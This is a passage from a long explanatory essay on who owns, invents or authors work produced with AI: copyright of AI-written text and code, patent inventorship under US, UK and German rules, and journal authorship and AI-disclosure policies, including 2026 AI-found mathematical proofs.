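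The German claimant would have been in a strong position on this point because he gave the Munich court his prompts step by step. Under *Li v. Liu*, he could reasonably argue that his choices and revisions showed intellectual investment, though a judge who followed the Zhangjiagang approach might still find too little of it.

Someone who uses an image generator might not own the prompts they write. *Copyright in AI Prompts* (McCarthy Tétrault, 2026) describes a November 2025 ruling in which a Shanghai court held that the prompts in a dispute over an image generator had no copyright. This is compatible with *Li v. Liu*, because a list of instructions may be too plain to qualify as a literary work but still help to show that its writer shaped a picture.

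The entries below apply the same tests, with less certainty, to the 600 words of the 1,000-word article that a model wrote and the person left unchanged. They are predictions, because most of these cases concerned pictures.

| Country | The person's claim to the 600 words | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| India | Possible, as the person who caused the model to write them | Thaler did far more than write prompts |
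| UK | Possible for 50 years under section 9(3) | The section covers works without a human author, and the article as a whole has one |
| Germany | Unlikely | The outline and prompts would have to dominate the model's wording |
| China | Possible if records show the person's choices | Courts differ on how much is enough |

### If AI-written code has no copyright

Computer programs are literary works in copyright law, so the doubts about those 600 words extend to a great deal of commercial software. Guadamuz argued in October 2026 that this makes the consequences of the popular belief that AI output has no copyright very hard to accept. If that belief were correct and only a quarter of new code were AI-generated, which he considers a very cautious assumption, a large part of a highly profitable industry's output would be in the public domain. Software licences, company valuations, mergers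 and funding rounds all rely on somebody owning the code. He also points out that the belief comes largely from a few US cases. He argues that either much software is unprotected or the law has to adapt, unless existing law already contains the necessary tools. The Indian and UK rules on computer-generated works might be such tools, although the UK proposes to drop its rule.

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argues that AI-generated code does not give its user copyright, however the model produces it, according to the abstract of his paper in Legal Theory Blog's *Lemley on the End of Software Copyright* (2026). If the model reproduces someone's proprietary code, the user can lose protection even for original code mixed in with it. Reproduced open-source code may come with a licence that requires the user to let others copy the program. If the code is new, it has no human author.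 Lemley still thinks that proprietary software will probably survive, and that the industry may persuade Congress to change the law.

His conclusion about copyright is too broad for programs that people and AI wrote together, since a limited US registration can still cover the human contribution. Some open-source licences also allow the code to go into closed products. But his view of the industry points to the best answer to Guadamuz, which is that software companies have never relied on copyright alone. A company that runs a program on its own servers can keep the code private and protect it as a trade secret. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses are already relying more on trade secrets, documenting what their engineers contribute, and keeping people involved in high-value projects.

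Copyright also never gave a company control over what its software does. In *Recreating Adobe*, Guadamuz (2026) discusses a developer who reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to help rebuild seven of Adobe's creative programs as free software. According to the project, this was done from public specifications and by watching how the originals behave, without copying Adobe's code. If so, Adobe's copyright in its code would do little to stop the project, even if people had written every line of that code.

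Guadamuz's warning is harder to answer for open-source software. Its code is public, so trade secrecy cannot protect it. Its licences set conditions on copying, and these depend on somebody owning the copyright. Some licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code as well. If nobody owns the AI-written parts, a company could copy them into a closed product despite that condition.

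## How patent offices decide who invented something when AI helped

Copyright does not protect ideas, but a patent does. Its owner can stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, even if they describe it differently or thought of it independently. Who counts as the inventor therefore depends on whose mind the idea formed in, and depends little on who wrote it down. A chatbot could draft every sentence of a patent application without affecting who the inventor is, as long as it added nothing to the invention.

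### An idea in somebody's mind

US courts define conception as the formation in the inventor's mind of "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The inventor needs a particular solution, not just a goal or a research plan, and it must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could make it work without extensive research. Someone who only makes the invention or shows that it works, which is called reduction to practice, is not normally an inventor.

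*AI Is Inventing Molecules* (Goldstein and Holman, 2026) describes several drug disputes that show how courts apply this. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr*, a company's researchers had the idea of using AZT against HIV, and government scientists then confirmed its activity against the virus. The government scientists were not inventors, because the company's researchers already had the complete idea, even though they did not yet know whether it would work. *MacMillan v. Moffett* had a similar outcome. MacMillan was the first to confirm a compound's activity, but Moffett had already conceived its structure. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai*, by contrast, nobody had previously conceived the active compound, so the researcher who identified its structure among several candidates was the inventor.

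A patent ends with numbered claims, each of which defines something the owner can stop others from making or using. The features listed in a claim are called its limitations. People can be joint inventors without contributing to every claim, but each claim needs at least one human inventor.

Stephen Thaler, whose copyright applications failed in the US and India, also applied for patents on two inventions that he attributed to his AI system DABUS. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, held that only a human being can be an inventor, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". The court said it was not deciding whether people can patent inventions they make with AI assistance. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has since given its examiners two different sets of guidance on that question.

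### Two sets of US guidance

The first answer, USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about joint inventors. Under the three *Pannu* factors, each inventor must:

- contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention
- make a contribution that is "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the full invention
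- do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

Someone who fails any one of these factors is not an inventor. Courts had used the factors to assess the contributions of several people. The USPTO extended them to one person working with an AI, so an examiner would compare the person's contribution with the whole invention, including whatever the model supplied. The person had to contribute significantly to every claim, but did not have to conceive everything alone. The applicant had to amend or cancel any claim to which no human had contributed significantly.

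In the typical cases the guidance described, someone could qualify as an inventor by writing a prompt in a way that draws out a particular solution, contributing significantly to the model's output, or building or training a model to solve the specific problem. Giving a model a problem would not usually be enough, and recognising that the output is valuable would not necessarily be enough either. Someone who merely owned or oversaw the model could not qualify.

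In November 2025, under a new director, the USPTO withdrew all of this guidance. Its replacement, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), uses the *Pannu* factors only to decide which of several people are joint inventors. An AI is not a person, so one person working with an AI raises no question of joint inventorship. The USPTO now treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, and asks only whether the person conceived the invention under the ordinary definition of conception.

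Patent commentators Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the law has not changed and that the new director is telling examiners to apply the same court rulings more flexibly. In *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance On Inventorship For AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the law firm Foley Hoag predicts a lower threshold. That is probably right in practice, since examiners no longer weigh the person's contribution against the model's. Read literally, though, the new test could be stricter, because it requires the person to have known all the limitations of the claimed invention, whereas a significant contribution was enough in 2024. Whether it is stricter depends on whether someone can conceive an invention by reading it on a screen.

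### A chemist and a model

Suppose a chemist wants a prostate-cancer drug that binds to a mutated receptor but not to the normal one. She types this goal into a general-purpose model, which proposes compound A, a structure nobody has described before. She recognises that A looks promising and makes it by a standard method, but finds that it binds to both receptors. She then works out that replacing one group of atoms should make it more selective, and makes the altered version, compound B. She wants to claim A, the use of A against prostate cancer, and B.

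Under either set of guidance, she had not conceived any compound when she stated the goal, because she had a problem but no particular solution.

Her claim to A would probably have failed in 2024. The model supplied the structure, and recognising its value would not have helped her much if another chemist could have seen it too. Making A by a standard method was reduction to practice rather than conception. In fields where results are hard to predict, however, courts sometimes treat conception as complete only when an experiment succeeds. She might have relied on this exception if her tests had revealed something about A that its structure did not suggest.

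Under the USPTO's 2024 guidance, building the AI model could strengthen a person's claim to be an inventor. In *Example 2*, which accompanied that guidance, two researchers design and train a model to produce prostate-cancer compounds with particular properties, then claim a compound exactly as the model generated it. The USPTO regarded both as inventors because building the model for that problem was a significant contribution to the compound. The 2025 guidance has no examples, and it is hard to say how this case would be decided now, because building a model is different from having the structure of its output in mind.

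The 2025 guidance leaves the most doubt about A. Once the chemist has read the model's output, she knows the complete structure and can describe it, and any competent chemist could make it. If conception means having the complete idea in mind, she has conceived A. She was also the first to do so, since the law does not recognise a model as having a mind, and this makes her position look like that of the successful researcher in *Bergendahl*. However, that researcher had to identify the active structure among several, while the chemist was given only one. If a colleague had given her A's structure, she would clearly not have been its inventor, and the 2024 guidance cited a case in which appreciating something derived from another inventor did not amount to conception.

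The 2025 guidance accepts that AI systems may "generate ideas", but describes them as tools of "the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention". This comparison assumes that the person conceived the invention, so it can't settle whether they did. After IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach* appeared, an anonymous reader asked whether there is always one inventor when only one human is involved, and answered that it depends, which seems a fair description of the law.

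Real drug research raises the same problem. Patent attorneys Goldstein and Holman describe a 2025 project in which generative models produced nearly 30 million candidate antibiotic structures. After filtering, the researchers synthesised and tested 22 compounds, and one of them, DN1, was highly active against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers had defined the problem and the selection criteria, but did not know DN1's structure until the model generated it. Goldstein and Holman offer no opinion on who legally invented it. The researchers seem to have a stronger claim to DN1 than the chemist has to A, because they set criteria for choosing among the candidates and tested the result, but the structure still came from the model.

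The claim to using A against prostate cancer combines the chemist's idea of targeting the mutated receptor with the model's compound. Goldstein and Holman discuss a similar split in research on idiopathic multicentric Castleman's disease, a rare disease of the lymph nodes. People identified a promising biological target, and an AI system separately ranked an existing drug, adalimumab, as the best candidate for treating the disease. A patient whose disease had resisted other treatment went into long-term remission after taking adalimumab. Identifying the target might have counted as a significant contribution to the new use in 2024, but in 2025 the USPTO would ask whether a person conceived the whole combination.

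The inventor of compound B is much easier to identify. The chemist conceived it when she had worked out the altered structure and a way to make it, probably before she returned to the lab. She built on a structure from the model, but inventors have always been free to build on other people's ideas. B would no longer be the easier case if the model had also proposed the alteration. A claim covering a family of compounds that includes both A and B would probably bring back the doubt about A.

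| Claimed feature | When the chemist has it in mind | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of A | On reading the output | Probably not her invention | Unclear |
| Use of A against prostate cancer | On combining the output with her goal | Possibly her invention | Unclear |
| Structure of B | On working out the alteration | Her invention | Her invention |

### The DABUS rulings in Europe

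The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) records that Thaler's UK application forms stated he was not an inventor. He argued that he had the right to patents on DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS. The court held that an inventor must be human. The law firm Ashurst explains that the court also found no legal rule by which an invention could pass from a machine to its owner. The doctrine that gives the owner of one thing certain other things it produces or absorbs covers only physical property. The UK patent office was therefore entitled to treat the applications as withdrawn.

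The court did not have to decide how much a person must do to count as an inventor, because Thaler had denied being one. Potter Clarkson's *DABUS* adds that the ruling doesn't address whether AI-generated inventions should be patentable. The European Patent Office also accepts only natural persons as inventors (Kretschmann, 2024, *DABUS*).

The German Federal Court of Justice (BGH) agreed that DABUS could not be an inventor but gave Thaler a way to get a patent. In June 2024, it held that an applicant can and must name a person as inventor even if an AI system was used to find the invention (BGH, 2024). According to heise online's *BGH on Dabus*, a human contribution must have "significantly influenced the overall success". Norton Rose Fulbright's *Germany* reports that this influence does not itself have to be inventive or substantial. The court thought that some person would always qualify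 because no system currently searches for technical solutions "without any human preparation or influence" (quoted in Foley & Lardner's *German High Court Rules AI-Generated Inventions Can Receive Patent Protection*).

The chemist could therefore probably name herself as the inventor of A in Germany. She set the goal, ran the model and tested the result, and the compound would not exist without her. In the US, setting that goal does not count as even partly conceiving A's structure. The German test is easier to meet than the US one when the model supplied the decisive idea, because it is based on her influence on the whole process.

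The BGH also let Thaler name himself as the inventor and add that he had induced DABUS to generate the invention. It considered the addition legally irrelevant and therefore not a reason to reject the application.

Such differences can affect applicants who file abroad first. They can normally rely on the foreign filing date in the US, but the USPTO will not allow this if the foreign application names an AI as the sole inventor. If it names a person and an AI together, the US application must list only the person as inventor.

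### When a patent names the wrong inventors

A patent owner can lose the whole patent if it names the wrong inventors. The leading ruling of 2026 concerns outdoor railings, not AI. Fortress Iron's owner had an idea for a cable railing that customers could buy as a ready-made panel, and an employee sketched it. The cables in the prototype rotated when tightened, so two people at a company in China suggested changes, which went into the final design. Fortress obtained two patents without naming either of the two as an inventor.

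Fortress later sued a competitor and acknowledged that both men were joint inventors. It found one and added him to the patent, but the other had left his job in 2016 and could not be traced. US law allows courts to correct such errors only after everyone concerned has had notice and an opportunity for a hearing. In *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc.*, Judge Lourie (2026) held for the Federal Circuit that the missing man was entitled to that notice and opportunity, and that a patent naming only some of the true inventors is invalid if nobody can correct it. Fortress sought a rehearing in May (*Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc*, 2026), but patent lawyers were still relying on the ruling in November.

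*Who Invented That?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, considers a patent that names a person as the inventor of a claim, but a lawsuit later reveals that an AI conceived the claim entirely. There would be nobody to substitute for the named person, and apparently no way to save the patent. The chemist's claim to A could fail in the same way if a court decided that reading the output was not conception.

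Goldstein and Holman think the danger extends to inventions that people and AI produced together. In their view, if a model makes a contribution that would have made a human a joint inventor, the named person's conception is incomplete, and nobody can correct the patent by adding the model. This is less convincing, because the missing man in *Fortress Iron* was an inventor under the Patent Act and a model is not. The USPTO argued in 2024 that the Act requires applicants to name only the people who invented something, however important the AI's contribution was. On that reading, a patent on B that names the chemist leaves nobody out. But the argument shows only that the list of human inventors is complete, so it doesn't help with A if no person conceived it.

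It is also unclear whether a single claim without a human inventor would invalidate a whole patent, including claims that people did invent. The law firm Nixon Peabody warned in November 2026 that it might, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026). *Fortress Iron* makes this possible but did not decide it. A cautious chemist could leave A out of her claims and patent only B, but competitors could then use A once her application was published, unless another patent covered it.

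Buyers and investors also face uncertainty about who contributed what to an AI-assisted invention. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that they should treat this uncertainty as a separate risk and include it in the invention's price.

Goldstein and Holman instead propose that Congress replace "individual" with "inventive entity" in the definition of an inventor, drop the oath that inventors must sign, and let the owner of an invention apply without naming an inventor. Otherwise, they argue, companies will keep more AI-assisted discoveries secret and invest less in drugs. They concede that companies cannot always keep medicines secret, because regulators require disclosure before approval. Their proposal would remove the risk to A, but it would also allow patents on inventions that no person conceived. In 2024 the USPTO said it required a human contribution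 partly because such patents could lock up knowledge that later human inventors need.

### What applicants should record, and whether anyone checks

Patent offices rarely investigate who had the idea. The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, and its examiners reject applications that list an AI. Its 2024 guidance also told examiners to look for evidence that a named person had not contributed enough, and reminded them that they could ask the applicant for information, but the USPTO expected that applicants would rarely need to submit anything about inventorship. The European Patent Office does not check whether the named inventor is the right one. Thaler's applications failed because he said that a machine was the inventor. An applicant who names a person and doesn't mention AI is unlikely to face questions.

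US applicants have a general duty to disclose information they know undermines their claim to a patent. This duty comes from a regulation, so withdrawing the 2024 guidance did not end it. But the US patent office has no equivalent of the Copyright Office's requirement to disclose AI-generated material. Scrutiny of AI's role in an invention is more likely to come years later, when a competitor accused of infringement demands the inventor's records. Crowell & Moring advises such competitors to ask how the patent owner used AI.

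Law firms therefore recommend keeping records from the start. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises companies to document human contributions and set up internal procedures that make clear who the inventors are. Nixon Peabody suggests asking inventors whether they used AI and keeping prompts specific enough to show that the model was carrying out a person's instructions. In its example, a researcher gives a model genetic data from particular cancer patients and tells it to find genes that meet stated conditions. Someone who only asked for possible treatments would need evidence of creative selection or testing afterwards.

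The chemist's most useful record would be a dated note describing B's structure and her reason for the change, written before she asked the model anything further. The USPTO stresses that inventors must be able to describe an invention in detail, since otherwise they cannot later prove they had a complete picture of it. Her chat log would help show that the alteration was her own idea, but it would also show a competitor that the model produced A in reply to a one-line request.

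The log can cause other problems. Golan, Cowles and Chaclas (2026), in *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights*, ask whether describing an invention to a consumer chatbot counts as public disclosure, which can endanger a later patent. They think some recent court decisions suggest it does. Nixon Peabody warns that public AI tools can also weaken trade-secret protection, and recommends that companies restrict their use. It adds that US judges have not yet said whether they accept the USPTO's 2025 approach, which does not bind them.

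## How journals assign authorship and require disclosure of AI use

Unlike a patent, which needs a person who had the idea, a journal article needs a person who takes responsibility for it. That person has to be able to explain the method and correct mistakes, and will lose their reputation if the data turn out to be invented. A journal can therefore publish the whole 1,000-word article under that person's name, including the 600 words the model wrote, as long as they take responsibility for all of it and disclose how they used AI.

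### Responsibility instead of a minimum share

In medicine, the best-known authorship rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under its general criteria, which predate chatbots, an author must have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data, helped to draft the text or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for the work.

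Under this test, a statistician who writes two paragraphs of a forty-page paper may qualify as an author, while a hired medical writer who drafts every page from other people's findings is normally listed in the acknowledgements. Because authorship doesn't depend on word count, a minimum share of human-written text would be a strange requirement to add. It would also be hard to apply, since the share depends on who gets credit for reworded passages.

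Accepting responsibility is not enough to make someone an author, however. Someone who asks a model for a complete study, then reads and signs it, has accepted responsibility but may have contributed nothing substantial to the design or the data. If so, the paper strictly speaking has no eligible author, just as the chemist's compound A may have no inventor.

Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) in refusing to list AI tools as authors, according to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*. COPE's main reason is that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for the work. The tool is also not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright licence.

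### What the medical editors ask for

In its January update, ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in a new Section V. Under the first part of that section, *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI-assisted technology, such as a chatbot or an image generator, to produce the work. Authors who did should describe how in both the cover letter and the article. Help from AI with writing normally belongs in the acknowledgements, and AI used in the research belongs in the methods section.

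ICMJE does not accept chatbots as authors, since a chatbot cannot answer for a paper's accuracy, integrity or originality. Human authors hold those responsibilities. They should review and edit AI output because it may be wrong, incomplete or biased. They should be able to state that neither the text nor the images contain plagiarism, and they must give full citations for quoted material. They may not cite AI output as a primary source. Hiding AI use may lead to corrective action, and journals may treat it as misconduct in some circumstances.

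ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* says that spelling and grammar checks are generally acceptable and that editors should judge content generation in the context of the work. An editor might accept 600 model-written words in an explanatory article but object to them in the conclusions of a drug trial. Authors should still disclose acceptable uses, since the same passage tells them to disclose if and how they used AI. Editors are supposed to ask authors about AI use and to remember that some will not admit it.

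### Where language editing ends

Journals agree that AI can't be an author but differ on whether to allow AI-generated content. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* (2026) examined the author instructions of 100 leading journals as they stood in July 2025. Of these, 97 barred AI authors and 96 required disclosure of AI use, and the journals that did neither mostly had no AI policy. Seventy-seven allowed AI-generated content and 16 prohibited it. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* found that, of the 84 journals with AI rules, only 22 allowed AI-generated content and 38 prohibited it. Part of the difference may come from how the two research teams interpreted phrases such as "content generation".

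Many journals exempt the lightest kind of AI help from disclosure. In *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, the obstetrician Shigeki Matsubara (2026) writes that journals usually require authors to disclose AI that they used to "create, review, revise, or edit" but not AI that checked grammar and spelling. He understandably finds these criteria unclear. Changing "the results was" to "the results were" is a grammar check, and replacing a clumsy sentence with a clearer one is editing, but a single click in a word processor can do both.

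Computer science shows how far the rules can diverge within one field. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) covered 65 conferences, of which 35 had disclosure policies. Most of those policies borrow closely from one of four learned societies:

- ACL (computational linguistics) and ACM (computing) tell authors when they have to disclose. Their criteria are how new the generated text is, or whether AI helped with the research or only with the writing.
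- AAAI (artificial intelligence) and IEEE (engineering) mostly just tell authors to disclose any use.

An author who used a model to polish the English might therefore have to disclose it to AAAI but not to ACL. None of the four societies specifies what a disclosure should contain. The journal *Science* permits AI help with writing but requires a clear declaration, according to *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025).

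The European Association of Science Editors (EASE) lets each journal decide whether authors must disclose the use of AI for language editing. Under its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication*, a journal may exempt such editing, treating it like spell-checking, or ask authors to declare it in the acknowledgements or in a separate AI section. EASE is stricter about research, where it wants authors to disclose AI used for data, analysis or code, and to mention AI-made figures in their captions as well as in the methods.

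EASE also warns editors that AI-edited text can be hard to tell from AI-generated text that a person has edited, so a journal that exempts only AI-edited text from disclosure relies on authors' honesty. The exemption is still sensible, because without it almost every paper would carry a statement about its grammar checker, and readers would soon ignore these statements. But journals could draw the line more clearly by requiring disclosure only when the model chose the wording. Authors would then have to disclose that a model rewrote a sentence, but not that it corrected "was" to "were".

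### Contribution statements, and one for the 1,000-word article

A contribution statement records which person did what. The most common scheme is the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, which has 14 roles. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) cites a count in which about 850,000 papers, or 22.5% of the 2024 publications with full text in one large database, used these roles. Such statements are meant partly to expose ghost authors, who did substantial work without credit, and gift authors, who received credit without doing any.

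*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical example, a grid of its eleven authors against the 14 roles. The roles include conceptualization, methodology, software, formal analysis, validation, supervision and funding acquisition. Writing has two roles, one for the original draft and one for review and editing.

The person could claim conceptualization and both writing roles for the 1,000-word article, and a reader would learn nothing about the 600 words. According to *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026), this gap exists because CRediT was designed for human contributors and assigns roles for the whole work rather than for particular sections or paragraphs. The proposal would describe the AI's role in each unit of text.

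*Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) instead attaches a card to each use of a model. One card lists the model (a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1), its settings, a digital fingerprint of the input files, the logs that the researchers released, and what they checked themselves. Labels on paragraphs show readers which passages a model wrote, but the card is more useful to a researcher who wants to repeat the step.

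Some preprint servers, which publish papers before peer review, have also begun to label AI's role. The server Hexagon hosts Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which presents a surprisingly fast method for a central problem in logic. Its page carries the labels "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". According to a provenance statement, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The label for human understanding is unusual, and no CRediT role covers it.

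For most articles, a paragraph of plain prose is enough to disclose AI use if it is specific. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) includes a good example. It states that OpenAI's Codex helped design the experiments, write the programs and interpret the results, and drafted substantial portions of the English text. It attributes the underlying framework to people and acknowledges that the exact model versions were not consistently recorded.

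The computer scientist William Kretschmer wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosure of AI use. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) opens with a shorter example, in which he names the model and lists what he used it for, including searching for legal precedents and finding words he could remember only by their definitions. He adds that he did all the writing himself.

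A statement for the 1,000-word article could read as follows:

> Contributions: [Name] – conceptualization; writing, original draft (in part); writing, review and editing. Use of AI: The author devised the argument and wrote the outline. [Model and version], used on [dates], drafted most of the text from that outline. Of the final 1,000 words, about 600 are unchanged from the model's draft, about 150 are the author's rewording of it, and about 250 are the author's own. The unchanged passages are mainly in [sections]. The author checked every factual claim and citation against its source, has kept the outline, the prompts and the model's first draft, and takes responsibility for the whole article.

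Few journals would ask for the word counts. The sentence about the argument and outline is more important, because nobody could learn that from the finished text. The sentence about checking should be included only if it is true. If the person had written the whole article and the model had only corrected its grammar, a one-line disclosure would be enough, and many journals would not require any.

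### How many authors disclose

*Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge*, the largest study of compliance, classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals and estimated how much AI-generated text appeared in the 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. It found that the policies did not stop the growth of AI-assisted writing. The estimate applies to groups of papers, not individual ones.

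The team also searched 164,579 full texts for disclosures of AI use. According to a summary in *Lexical Diffusion*, a later study of ophthalmology articles, about 75,000 of these papers dated from 2023 or later, and only 76 of those, about one in a thousand, disclosed using AI.

By comparison, about 14% of 2024 biomedical abstracts in the PubMed database contained signs of AI-generated text, according to a count in *Nature* that *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* cites. If the same share held among the 75,000 papers, around 10,500 would contain AI text, or roughly 140 for each one that disclosed it. The comparison is rough because the samples cover different subjects and periods. Some of the AI text will also have come from polishing that the journal exempted, and some papers may have come out before the journal had a policy, so not every author who didn't disclose broke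 a rule. But exemptions would have to cover more than 99% of cases to explain the whole gap, which seems very unlikely.

*Lexical Diffusion* found a higher rate in a single ophthalmology journal, where 28 of 633 research articles (4.4%) disclosed AI writing help between January 2024 and May 2026. It counted the journal's declaration statements instead of searching full texts across many fields. Giving authors a fixed place for the declaration may lead more of them to disclose, though the later period could also explain some of the difference.

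The gap between AI use and disclosure looks even wider in orthopaedics. Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal (2026), in *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, report that researchers have detected AI-generated text in nearly 90% of the field's publications, while disclosure remains extremely low. That figure depends on the detector and on how much AI text a paper must contain to be counted, so it doesn't mean that models drafted 90% of the papers.

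Tara Abrishami of the research group Epoch AI found that 4% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in April 2026 and 25% did so in August. Abrishami also found that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). The increase in acknowledgements could reflect more use, more candour or both.

Matsubara suggests that authors elsewhere may not disclose AI use because journals rarely explain how they evaluate a disclosure. Authors may worry that reviewers will mark down a well-written manuscript once they learn that AI helped. Some may also worry that editors will wonder why they submitted important data in awkward English when help was available. Journals could easily remove some of this worry by stating that an honest disclosure will not count against the paper. Unclear rules probably also contribute. Ans, Maggio and colleagues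 (2026) note in *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* that editors of these journals told researchers that submissions rarely include disclosures and that it is unclear when authors should make them.

### Three mathematical cases from 2026

In most articles the model supplies wording, but in mathematics it has begun to supply the result. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) is a set of recommendations from mathematicians to AI companies, written after a survey with more than 600 replies. It describes the field's traditional norm that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. A person can now prompt a model for a proof without being able to do any of these things.

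The mathematician Marco Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, asks who contributed what when a system produces a proof after hundreds or thousands of prompts. Trombetti distinguishes between the person who chose the problem, guided the exploration and selected the final argument, and the system that generated the text. Three releases from the autumn and winter of 2026 recorded these contributions in different ways.

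On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). The accompanying notes warned of possible errors in results without computer-checkable proofs, and the degree of checking varied across results (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

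The second case concerns two famous problems in computer science. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers contains three that add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. Many researchers had assumed that no method for either problem could be substantially faster than the textbook ones. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted this for both problems in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. On the first page, they credit Claude with discovering the algorithm and state that they worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend it, derived further consequences, and made the presentation accessible. They also report that Claude verified the main results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. They "take full responsibility for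 this paper".

The third is a paper signed by Claude, which Anthropic released on 2 December. It settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved rule for moving the points of such a space, must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that does not. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) records that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the work and improved its presentation.

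| Work | Who found the proof | What people did | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 722 manuscripts | Internal OpenAI model | Supplied the problems, released and sorted the results | OpenAI, which withdrew the faulty papers |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Claude | Simplified, strengthened, extended and explained the algorithm | The two named authors |
| Invariant subspace problem | Claude | Read and confirmed the proof, improved the presentation | Anthropic in practice, though Claude signed |

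### Who can answer for a proof that a computer has checked?

ICMJE's first reason for refusing AI authors is that they cannot be responsible for accuracy. That reason is weaker for formal mathematical proofs than for medical research. Go Check Yourself, which audits mathematical claims, rebuilt Anthropic's formal proof on its own system and ran it through three separate checking programs, all of which accepted it. The auditors therefore did not have to trust Claude or take Anthropic's word for the result. Two preprints from 2023 had claimed the opposite result, though each had a human author who could take responsibility for it.

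A program checks only the statement it is given, however, so these programs could also have accepted a proof of a slightly different problem if Anthropic had formalised that instead. A person has to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. The auditors checked the definitions to confirm that the theorem concerned Hilbert spaces and not merely Banach spaces, a broader class for which counterexamples had existed since the 1980s. They also removed the word "closed" from the formal statement, and the proof failed, as it should.

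The check also can't show whether a formally correct proof uses somebody's idea without credit, and Scientific American reports complaints that language models often use ideas this way. Alman and Vassilevska Williams were well placed to deal with the problem because they had tried similar approaches without success and knew the older work that Claude's algorithm builds on. When a colleague complains about a missing citation, somebody has to judge the complaint and correct the paper.

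A company can do that. COPE's point about legal status rules out Claude as an author but not Anthropic or OpenAI. In May, OpenAI was the only listed author of a paper on the Erdős unit distance problem in geometry. When a blogger singled out the people who had prompted the model and checked the proof, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck objected because he considered the result an achievement of the whole company. OpenAI also quickly withdrew the three faulty manuscripts, as a journal would want a responsible author to do.

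But a company can accept responsibility for a proof that nobody in it fully understands. That would fall short of the mathematicians' norm, even if the proof were correct. Hexagon's label, "Human understanding: some parts", at least shows that the understanding is incomplete. Someone outside the company can also supply the understanding, as the mathematician Cătălin Badea did by publishing a step-by-step explanation of Claude's construction. Badea can answer questions about the proof despite having neither found nor released it.

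OpenAI has raised the best objection to the present rule. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which accompanied an earlier set of results, argued that naming human authors for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work. The company took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts but did not claim to have found the arguments, whereas a byline normally implies both. If only people may be named as authors, readers may credit them with a discovery they did not make, which was also Thaler's complaint about the Indian copyright register.

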